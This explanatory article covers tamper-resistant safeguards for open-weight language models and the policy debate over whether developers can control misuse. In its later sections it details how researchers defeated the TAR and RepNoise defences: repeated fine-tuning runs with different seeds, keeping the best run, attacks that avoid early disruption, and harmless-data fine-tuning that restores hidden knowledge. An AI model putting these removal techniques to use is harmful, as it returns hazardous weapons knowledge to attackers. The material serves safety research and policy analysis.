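# Tamper-Resistant Safeguards and the Duties of Open-Weight AI Developers

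## What does it mean to say that developers cannot control an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, while a developer that publishes weights gives up much of its say over what people do with them. Since 2024, many open-weight developers, along with investors and allies, have argued that they cannot control misuse of their models and so should not be held responsible for it. Meanwhile, researchers have tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections in the weights themselves that remain, or are very hard to remove, when somebody alters the model. How far that work weakens the developers' argument depends on what "control" means, and people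 in the debate have used the word in at least three different senses.

### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text well across trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words). This stage, called pretraining, takes enormous amounts of computing and supplies most of the model's knowledge. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, according to Understanding AI's July 2024 article *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. At the article's price of about $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, the computing alone would have cost roughly $38 million.

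Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It works much like the original training but starts from weights that already hold the grammar, chemistry and programming the model learned, so a comparatively small set of examples can change the model's behavior. This makes fine-tuning cheap. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the computing cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars. The comparison with Meta's model is loose because the models are different, but the two costs differ by a factor of thousands.

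Before releasing a model, developers fine-tune it, partly on examples in which it declines harmful requests. Through this refusal training, Meta taught Llama to turn down requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and bomb-making. The training changes how the model responds but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, and anyone who fine-tunes the model again on examples in which it complies can bring that knowledge back out. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, even when nobody intends it to, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

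A derivative model is a copy or modified version of a released model. People make further derivatives from these, often across several countries, and whoever makes one can rename it and put it inside another product without saying where it came from.

### What stays behind on the server

When a company hosts its own model, every request passes through its machines. It can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts. It can run separate programs, called filters, that block dangerous requests or answers. It can also change or withdraw the model.

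Casper and colleagues explain why these controls stop working once a model's weights are published. A filter is separate software from the model, so a person who runs the model at home can leave the filter off. Monitoring and account bans depend on traffic, and a downloaded model sends none to its developer. Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where Alibaba, Qwen's developer, has no account to suspend. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

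Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from the sharing site Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could take down the official page, but the downloaded copies would still work.

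Cleverly worded prompts get past the refusals of closed models as well as open ones, and researchers have carried out some fine-tuning attacks through closed developers' paid fine-tuning services. But a closed developer can see such an attack in its logs and respond, while an open-weight developer has to build any protection into the weights before releasing them.

### Why developers publish weights anyway

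The freedom that lets a stranger remove safeguards is also why people want these models. A firm can adapt a strong model to its own work without paying to train one, and can keep its customers' data on its own machines. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that make or distribute open software and models, cited lower costs for startups and universities, and uses in medicine and science. Understanding AI reported that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in July 2024 that open weights help small players bring ideas to market, and that Mark Zuckerberg argued the same week that they keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Open weights also help safety research. DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent groups study the internals of a model close to the frontier, which customers of closed developers cannot do.

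Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds examples of models that the market would probably not have produced. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Another model is small enough to diagnose cassava disease on a farmer's phone with no signal.

Open-weight models are now very widely used. In Mozilla's 2026 survey, 79% of developers said they used open models and 71% said they used closed ones, with half using both. Projects built on open models reached production less often than those built on closed ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten busiest models in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China, though this counts only traffic that goes through OpenRouter. At Airbnb, Chinese models help with about 80,000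 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them could take six months.

Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones, though how close depends on the test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open-weight model's score on December 3 and counted back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index. Barry finds a longer lag on cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of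 four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers can train towards questions they have seen. If so, the private figure is more accurate. None of these comparisons can include the models that labs have built but not released.

Even the longest of these estimates is under a year. A closed developer may keep a dangerous ability behind filters and identity checks, but an open-weight model with a comparable ability becomes available to download some months later. The House committee cites a case from September 2026, when an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits on its own. The developer reported that its level was comparable to that of Mythos Preview, an American model that its maker had held back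 from general release five months earlier.

### Who said it, and what they wanted

The claim that developers cannot control misuse took its familiar form in 2024, during the debate over California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm from those models and their derivatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

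Many opponents of SB 1047 compared AI models to everyday products. Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, wrote in April that model developers can't guarantee that nobody will use their model for harm, any more than the developers of a word processor can. Howard runs the AI lab Answer.AI. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face also used the word processor comparison in August, giving the example of a criminal typing a ransom note, and said it was unreasonable to expect open models to "control the actions of their end users". Brooks (2024), in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, used the example of a paper company that had to monitor what its customers print, and argued that open developers have "limited control over downstream experimentation". Brooks was then head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator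 Stable Diffusion. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, used the example of a car modified by its driver. Midha was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in open-source AI companies.

Trade groups and politicians took up this argument. A coalition letter that the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) published in June objected to holding developers liable "for actions beyond their control". NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, quoted eight of California's members of Congress, who thought it unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products". The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, then the largest American publisher of open weights, argued that developers would release less if they feared being held responsible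 for everything others did with their code. Not all supporters of the bill denied that it might have this effect, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that any developer the bill stopped should have stopped anyway.

These people agreed more on the premise than on what followed from it. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with the law aimed only at malicious users. Mozilla and its co-signatories wanted responsibility to be proportional to each party's ability to cause or mitigate harm. If Midha is right, no result from tamper-resistance research could change who should be held responsible. But under Mozilla's principle, a developer who can build a lasting safeguard has a larger share of the responsibility than one who cannot, so it becomes important to find out whether a developer can build one.

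By 2026, both supporters and critics of open release accepted much of the premise that developers cannot control an open-weight model, and critics were using it in their own arguments. The House committee cites the low price of removing safeguards as a danger of Chinese models. In their survey, Casper and 21 colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The group includes Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, and a researcher at Hugging Face, which had asked for changes to the bill.

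### Three readings of "cannot control"

Sometimes the claim means that developers cannot monitor or recall copies of the model. Brooks meant this when he pointed out that people had downloaded Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month and that no developer could "shutdown" files on other people's computers. He was right, and the same is true of any publicly released software or book. This is also part of the value of open weights, because a developer who could trace every use would also be reading its users' private data. But developers lose this control only when they release the model. Before then, they choose the training data and tests and decide whether to publish at all, so their lack of control after release does not excuse careless choices before it.

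Another claim is that developers cannot stop users from removing the safeguards. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had this in mind when he warned of "indefinite liability for any adversarial re-training". Whether the claim is true is an empirical question, best answered by measuring how much money, data and skill removal takes. Casper and colleagues think that practical techniques can at best make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous, which could still be worthwhile. If removal cost a few thousand dollars, a hobbyist or small criminal group could manage it, but if it cost several million, it would take a government or a rich organisation, and some of these could train their own model instead. Brooks complained that under SB 1047, safety was expected to hold against ten million dollars' worth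 of modification by sophisticated attackers, but a developer could fail that test and still prevent nearly everyone else from removing the safeguards.

Another question is how much misuse developers can foresee. Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry group, objected that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harm from third parties. A developer such as Meta cannot know which of millions of users will commit which crime, but it can foresee the general kinds of misuse. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people openly publish language models with the refusals trained out, so a developer releasing a model today can expect some users to do the same. It is partly a legal question whether foreseeing the kind of misuse is enough or whether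 a developer must foresee something closer to the particular act, because negligence depends on what precautions a sensible person would take against foreseeable harm.

Research on tamper resistance addresses the claim about removing safeguards. It gives developers no way to trace copies, and it does little about misuse that needs no tampering, such as the ransom note, which looks like any other writing request. But it bears indirectly on the other two claims. If nobody could afford to restore a model's dangerous ability, losing track of its copies would matter much less. And each published demonstration of a safeguard being removed makes it harder for later developers to claim they could not have foreseen the removal of their own.

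## How are safeguards built to survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can undo safety training quickly because both work in the same way. During training, a program shows the model a batch of examples and measures how badly the model predicts them, which is called the loss. The program then uses a quantity called the gradient to work out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights a little in that direction. Each such move is called a step, and a setting called the learning rate determines how far it goes. An attacker may need very few examples to remove refusals. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service and cost less than 20 cents.

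A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot stop others from fine-tuning them, but it does choose the weights they start from. Researchers have therefore looked for weights that work normally as released but are a poor starting point for harmful training. To produce them, they modify a finished model, whereas data filtering removes dangerous material before training begins.

### Self-destructing models

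*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) measures how much a released model helps an attacker compared with one whose weights are random. For a given number of examples of the harmful task, it takes the best score an attacker could reach from the released weights and subtracts the best score the same effort could reach from random weights. If the result is zero or less, the developer's pretraining has given the attacker no advantage. The paper calls such a model self-destructing, meaning that it learns the harmful task no faster than an untrained model would.

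Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), a method from Henderson and colleagues, has one training loop inside another. The inner loop simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on a harmful task for a few steps. The outer loop measures how well the attacked copy does that task and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do worse. It also trains the model on a task that the developer wants it to keep doing well. Researchers normally use nested loops like these, known as meta-learning, to find weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly, but MLAC uses them to make the harmful task harder to learn.

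The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain able to identify a person's profession but be hard to train to identify their gender. They replaced the pronouns with "they" and "their", because even an untrained model could otherwise learn the gender task from ten examples. A test attacker then had 50 tries to find the best fine-tuning settings. With MLAC, the attacker did about as well as with an untrained model, however much data it had. An older method that removes gender information without simulating fine-tuning had no apparent effect. Simulated attacks of 16 steps were enough, even though the test attacker could take up to 1,000. This was encouraging because long simulated attacks take a lot of computation, and later methods have relied on short ones to protect against much longer real attacks.

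Blocking one classification task in a tiny model is very different from stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Henderson and colleagues said their method needed testing on larger models and more tasks. They noted that the developer must know the harmful task in advance and collect data on it, and they expected attackers to learn to overcome some of the techniques. They did the work partly to give regulators an alternative to restricting access to open models, which they thought might happen if people kept adapting the models for harm.

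### Turning harmful representations into noise

As text passes through a language model, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the next layer uses. A model with refusal training still forms detailed representations of harmful text, so an attacker can quickly put them back to use. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to destroy that detail. Their method, RepNoise, trains the model to minimise a loss with three parts:

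L = ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent

Here ℓ_stability is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and minimizing it keeps the model useful. The noise term, ℓ_noise, measures how far the representations of harmful text are from Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve). Reducing it leaves less information in those representations for an attacker to recover. The last term, ℓ_ascent, is the prediction error on harmful answers, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. The numbers α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

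Training the model to have higher error on harmful answers, without adding RepNoise's noise, mostly changed the last layers and failed against stronger attacks. RepNoise needed to change the earlier layers too. When Rosati and colleagues kept roughly the first third of the layers fixed, the defence failed completely, while fixing the last third made almost no difference.

The researchers tested RepNoise on Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model with seven billion weights, and used a classifier to score how harmful its answers were from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to 0.74, but the RepNoise model's score reached only 0.12. RepNoise lowered the model's result on a general knowledge test by about one percentage point, and the model could still learn harmless tasks such as turning data into sentences. It also resisted attacks using types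 of harm, such as violence and crime, that the researchers had left out of the defence training.

However, all of those types came from the same dataset. The defence could break when the attacker used a different set of harmful questions, a higher learning rate or more data. Rosati and colleagues reported these failures and said that RepNoise was not yet a comprehensive defence. Its dependence on familiar data is a serious weakness because a real attacker has no reason to use the defender's dataset.

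### Making harmful training destroy the model

Wang and colleagues thought that earlier defences failed because harmful fine-tuning still moved the weights in a direction useful to the attacker, who could then fine-tune more aggressively. Their method, SEAM, makes more aggressive fine-tuning damage the model. It compares the gradients for harmful and ordinary examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. SEAM trains the model to bring this similarity down towards −1, so that a step that improves harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse.

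The full loss is:

L = L_ul + α · L_up + β · L_sd

L_sd is the similarity between the two gradients. L_ul is the negative of the model's error on harmful answers, so minimising it makes the model worse at giving them. An attacker then needs more fine-tuning steps to succeed, and each step does more damage to the model. L_up is the error on refusals of the same harmful requests. It keeps the model stable, and without it the model scored close to random guessing after SEAM training. As before, α and β are weights.

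On Llama-2-7B, SEAM lowered average accuracy on four general tests by less than one point before any attack. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the protected model on 1,000 harmful examples, and the attack did not produce a model that was both harmful and capable. At low learning rates, the model's answers stayed mostly harmless. At the highest rate, its average accuracy on the general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of them, while an undefended model lost little.

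An obvious way around this is to mix ordinary data into the attack so that the model keeps its general ability. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, the SEAM model kept its general ability and its harmfulness score reached 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. That is just below the 10% at which Wang and colleagues would call a model compromised. They tested a few other attacks aimed at SEAM, but left for future work attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving general ability, which a capable attacker would probably try. They also did not test very large models.

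### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR), which applies MLAC's nested loops to a modern chatbot. The researchers later corrected some errors and re-ran their tests, so the figures in the final version (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) are more reliable.

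"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" describes two kinds of safeguard built into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion weights. One was unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, in this case about biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity. The other was a set of refusals meant to withstand fine-tuning. The paper assumes that attackers have all the weights but only enough computing power for about 500 steps of fine-tuning. It sets aside attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the pretraining cost, on the grounds that they could train a model without safeguards instead. But the gap between those two budgets is large. At 64 examples per step, 500 steps use 32,000 examples, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

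For unlearning, TAR starts by giving the model an initial safeguard that need not resist tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to map its representations of hazardous text to fixed random values while keeping its predictions on other text accurate. They measured the effect with WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. The initial safeguard cut the model's biosecurity score from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average.

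The inner loop then simulates attacks. For biosecurity, it used six simulated attackers, one for each combination of three kinds of training data and two learning rates. One kind of data began with ordinary text and switched to biology partway through. Each attacker fine-tuned the current model for 64 steps.

After each attack, the outer loop measures how much hazardous knowledge the model has recovered, using text that the simulated attacker did not train on. It then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the next attack will recover less. Calculating exactly how each original weight affected the outcome of 64 steps would take far too much computation in a model with billions of weights, so TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, an approximation common in meta-learning. It also takes measurements at several points along the same attack, which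 avoids running a separate attack for each measurement. The outer loop repeats this 750 times.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

In the first half, attack(θ) is the weights a simulated attacker ends up with after starting from θ. D_TR is the held-out hazardous text, and L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model still handles that text badly. E means the average over the simulated attacks. In the second half, D_retain is ordinary text, and L_retain measures how much of its ability on that text the model has lost. λ_TR and λ_retain, which were 4 and 1 for biosecurity, set the balance between resisting attacks and staying useful.

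The retain loss has two parts of its own:

L_retain(θ; D_retain) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_θ₀(x)‖²]

Here x is a passage of ordinary text, E is the average over such passages, and L_LM is the model's usual prediction error. The model's internal representation of the passage is h_θ(x), and h_θ₀(x) is the representation before tamper-resistance training. The squared distance between them, ‖ ‖², grows as the model drifts from how it used to process ordinary text.

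### Why TAR uses entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An attacker's fine-tuning normally minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. MLAC uses the obvious defence, which is to make this loss as high as possible after an attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's cross-entropy loss and found that the model learned to resist only the start of an attack. The loss rose sharply in the first few steps, then fell and stayed low, so the safeguard would hardly hinder an attacker who kept going. Maximising cross-entropy can also make training unstable, since the loss has no upper limit.

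TAR therefore trains the model to have high entropy after an attack. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities across tokens, and is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln(128,256), or about 11.76. A model at this maximum cannot predict the next token, and its cross-entropy is high as well. TAR minimises its loss, so L_TR is negative entropy. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually made no progress at any of their 64 steps.

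In one longer test of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7. The same attack defeated LLMU, an existing unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training also made the protection last longer, so a developer can increase resistance by using more computing.

Entropy would be a poor choice for refusals, because the model should give a clear answer instead of a random one. For refusals, L_TR compares the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer, and is low when the refusal is still more likely after the attack.

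### What TAR's own tests found

Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways, each typically with 500 steps of fine-tuning, and the chemical and cybersecurity models in 24 ways. They varied the data, the learning rate and the fine-tuning method. The general knowledge scores in the table are accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, excluding subjects related to the hazardous topic.

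| Subject | WMDP score without a defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | General knowledge without a defence | General knowledge with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR did much better than any earlier method. With LLMU, the best earlier method in biosecurity, the score rose back to 61.3%. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, a large loss for a company that wants people to choose its model. Reducing λ_TR cut the biosecurity model's loss from 12.6 points to 4.8 but raised its score after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

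The biosecurity average also combines very different results. In 18 of the 26 attacks the score stayed at 30% or below, so the attacker recovered almost nothing. In the other eight it rose to between 43% and 68%. Two of these used a learning rate ten times lower than the lowest in the simulated attacks, and reached 60% and 61%. Another two used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged, and reached 68% and 62%. This method is popular and takes little compute, so it is one of the first an attacker would try. An attacker needs only one method that works, and the most successful one recovered nearly all the knowledge.

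Tamirisa and colleagues thought future work could fix such gaps by adding more kinds of simulated attack, and they had some evidence for this. Attacks that mixed ordinary and hazardous training had broken an earlier version of TAR, bringing the biosecurity score to 58.7%. After they added a similar attack to the inner loop, the score fell to 29.7%. They could make this change because they found the weakness before releasing the model, but a developer who finds one after release can protect only later models.

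The refusal results were much weaker. After fine-tuning on examples of harmful answers, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, against 72.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its ordinary refusals. Before any attack, the TAR model complied more often than Llama, at 31.4% against 14.7%. It also scored lower on a test of conversation, 6.3 against 8.1. Few developers would accept more harmful answers for ordinary users in exchange for a small improvement after tampering. Refusals may be easier to undo because the model still has the knowledge, which leaves an attacker much less to rebuild.

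Tamirisa and colleagues listed other limits. They had tested only fine-tuning on example answers, and there are other ways to alter a model. Training against simulated attacks would be expensive for larger models. A TAR model could learn economics without regaining much hazardous knowledge, but when it resisted an attack, its general ability fell too. An honest user whose data happened to include hazardous biology could therefore end up with a bad model and not know why.

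The final version also reports two mistakes in the original work, found after outside researchers re-tested TAR. The text meant to preserve general ability contained a lot of hazardous material, which left the model vulnerable to some cleverly worded prompts. A software bug also made the test attacks go through their data in orders already used in training. The first version reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and an average biosecurity score of 31.3%. After the corrections, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed consistent resistance for only about 500 steps.

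### Newer methods

Researchers have kept working on TAR's main weaknesses, but their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for these safeguards, points out that papers in the field use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

One weakness of TAR is that its simulated attacks are short, because the outer loop needs a new one for every adjustment. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which simulates a 300-step attack and records the total change to the weights. Over the next 1,000 training steps, PATCHER adds that change to the model and trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite the change. It took slightly less computing time than TAR in the same tests.

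On a small Qwen model, PATCHER cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded after an attack from 56.0% with ordinary safety training to 18.2% when the attacker's data came from the same collection as the defender's. When the data came from another collection, the share fell only from 76.1% to 71.4%. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training in both cases, with 91.2% of harmful requests succeeding in the first. The comparison may be a little unfair to TAR because it tested refusals, which had been TAR's weaker use from the start.

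From MLAC to the latest work, these defences have depended on familiar data. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a new defence of this kind and warns that its protection may weaken when the harmful behavior differs from the examples used to build it. A stronger claim appears in the title of a November 2026 paper, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*.

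Some researchers have changed the aim instead. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to stop a released model from acquiring a chosen ability, even from new data. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) gives up full openness by having the developer release most of the weights for anyone to train but protect a small part that matters for safety, for example by encrypting it. The paper considers an attacker with a single graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples. That fits a hobbyist reasonably well, but a criminal group could easily afford more.

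### What the TAR authors claimed for policy

TAR first appeared on August 1, 2024, during the debate over SB 1047. The paper's original abstract said that "tamper-resistance is a tractable problem". Dan Hendrycks was one of its senior authors, and his Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, supplied computing for the research.

Tamirisa and colleagues said that progress on tamper-resistant safeguards would give regulators and developers a valuable tool for reducing the conflict between the benefits of open weights and the danger of misuse. They thought it would help developers keep releasing open-weight models while complying with regulation. They suggested that developers whose models were easy to alter might face liability under existing tort law.

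Tamirisa and colleagues' results gave some support to the idea that developers could do more than their allies had claimed. Fine-tuning easily defeated the earlier unlearning methods they tested, while TAR withstood most of their attacks on one fairly small model. But they did not show that a developer could protect a leading model with acceptable trade-offs, or protect even this small one against a cheap and common kind of fine-tuning. In the abstract of the final version, they claim less than in the first, saying only that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". In their list of limitations, they write that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get round it, so developers should treat it as a supplement to other protections.

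## How quickly were these safeguards broken?

The first paper on TAR came out on August 1, 2024, and just over four months later researchers published a demonstration that ordinary fine-tuning could undo it. Tamirisa and colleagues released the first protected models on August 7 and a corrected biosecurity model on October 14, after they found the contaminated training text. On December 10, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) reported in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that they had restored most of the corrected model's score on hazardous biology and had also defeated RepNoise, which dated from May.

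The weaknesses came to light sooner than these dates suggest. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) say in the final version of their paper that they ﻿finished testing the first TAR model before the corrected one appeared, which means they finished less than ten weeks after the first model's release. Tamirisa and colleagues had already reported in the August paper that two of their 28 attacks, both using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, succeeded against TAR.

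The Princeton and Google researchers who re-tested TAR wanted this kind of research to succeed. One of them was Peter Henderson, the lead author of *Self-Destructing Models*. They chose TAR and RepNoise because the teams behind them had said clearly which attacks they meant to stop and where their defences failed. The researchers then used only those kinds of attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their claims as the problems emerged. Their August abstract claimed protection against thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues quoted the paper's 5,000-step figure when describing what they were testing. Tamirisa and colleagues changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the version they presented at ICLR, a machine learning conference, on April 25, 2025. They also cited the re-test in this version and thanked five of the people who had carried it out.

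Researchers should correct themselves like this, but the correction came too late for the debate over SB 1047. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, before either the corrected model or the re-test appeared, so anyone who cited TAR while the bill was pending had only the larger claim to rely on.

The safeguards Qi and colleagues broke were research prototypes, not company products. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemma models and xAI's Grok 1 as having no tamper-resistant safeguards.

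### Running the same attacks again

A fine-tuning program normally shuffles its training examples into an order determined by a number called the random seed, and that order affects the final weights. Rosati and colleagues had turned shuffling off when they tested RepNoise, and the software bug in TAR's tests had much the same effect. Both teams had therefore tested attacks with the examples in a fixed order, which a real attacker would have no reason to keep.

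Qi and colleagues ran three of the attacks from TAR's own tests five times each, with different seeds. They used the original code and settings, apart from fixes to make the shuffling work. In the original tests, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the model's WMDP biosecurity score to about 45%. In the re-test, the best run of every attack raised the score above 60%, not far below the roughly 70% that the model scores without TAR. The originally reported scores all fell within the range of the five new runs, so Tamirisa and colleagues had reported their results accurately but had not run the attacks often enough.

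RepNoise did no better. Qi and colleagues repeated its original test five times with shuffling turned on, at three learning rates. At two of them, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as the same model with no defence. When they used widely used training software instead of Rosati and colleagues' own attack code, the protection disappeared more consistently, so some of RepNoise's apparent strength had come from a weak test attack. They also found that 75.3% of the items in the RepNoise test set appeared in its training data, which made the test a poor guide to how the model would handle unfamiliar requests.

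One lucky run matters because an attacker can keep the best result and discard the rest. If an attack works one time in five, the chance that at least one of five runs works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With 20 runs, it is about 99%. The attacker works on a private copy, so nobody else sees the failures.

Averaging results across runs can make a failed defence look successful. If four runs ended at 25% and one at 62%, the average would be only 32.4%, but the attacker would have a model from the fifth run that had regained most of its hazardous knowledge.

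Extra runs are also cheap. Qi and colleagues estimated that each attack on TAR took between 4.4 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. At Understanding AI's price of $100 million for 10²⁶ operations, each run would cost between about 40 cents and $2.50. The estimates are rough, and small jobs use hardware less efficiently than large ones, so the real cost could be several times higher, but a hobbyist could still afford many runs. These figures leave out the suitable data and skill that an attacker also needs.

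### Hidden knowledge

Qi and colleagues doubted that either defence had removed any knowledge. They reasoned that a model that had lost knowledge shouldn't regain it from training on material that doesn't contain it. They fine-tuned the corrected TAR model on text that its makers had wanted it to remember, and its score on hazardous biology largely recovered. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions.

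The first TAR model revealed some of its knowledge even without fine-tuning. The usual way to score WMDP is to check which of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability, and by that measure it scored 24%, about the same as guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's normal chat format and had people or OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the full written answers, the score rose above 45%. The corrected model did not have this weakness, but the result shows that a low WMDP score alone is poor evidence of unlearning, because a model may fail to rank the right letter first and still be able to write the correct answer.

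Qi and colleagues also looked into why some attacks on TAR failed. The training program made very large changes to the weights at the start of those attacks, and they suspected that these changes wrecked the model before it could relearn anything. If so, TAR worked mostly by making the model break under attack rather than by erasing the hazardous knowledge. An attack designed to avoid the early disruption consistently recovered most of that knowledge, with almost no extra computation. In one of the most impressive results from TAR's own tests, the attacker's loss stayed high for 1,000 steps. The model may have been too damaged to learn much of anything, and a different attack could avoid that damage.

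### What TAR did to ordinary abilities

Tamirisa and colleagues mainly used MMLU to check how their biosecurity safeguard affected the model's other capabilities. Qi and colleagues then ran a wider set of tests on the corrected model.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 24.9% |
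| Writing computer programs | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered, HEx-PHI | 4.3% | 18.8% |

These figures favor TAR. The protected model was very sensitive to small changes in question format, so Qi and colleagues tried two formats for each test and reported the better result.

MMLU did not detect most of the damage because the model only has to favour one of four letters. Solving a mathematics problem takes several sentences of coherent working, and the TAR model often wrote nonsense. It also wrote nonsense in reply to many of 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?". The first TAR model had handled these questions much better, so the correction improved safety on one test but left the model less useful to biology students.

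The last two rows of the table are more worrying for a developer. Training the model to forget about biological weapons seems to have weakened its ordinary refusals, so it complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests before anyone had attacked it. A company that released this model would accept a large loss of quality and a new safety problem for a safeguard that a few repeated attacks could undo.

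### What future tests should do

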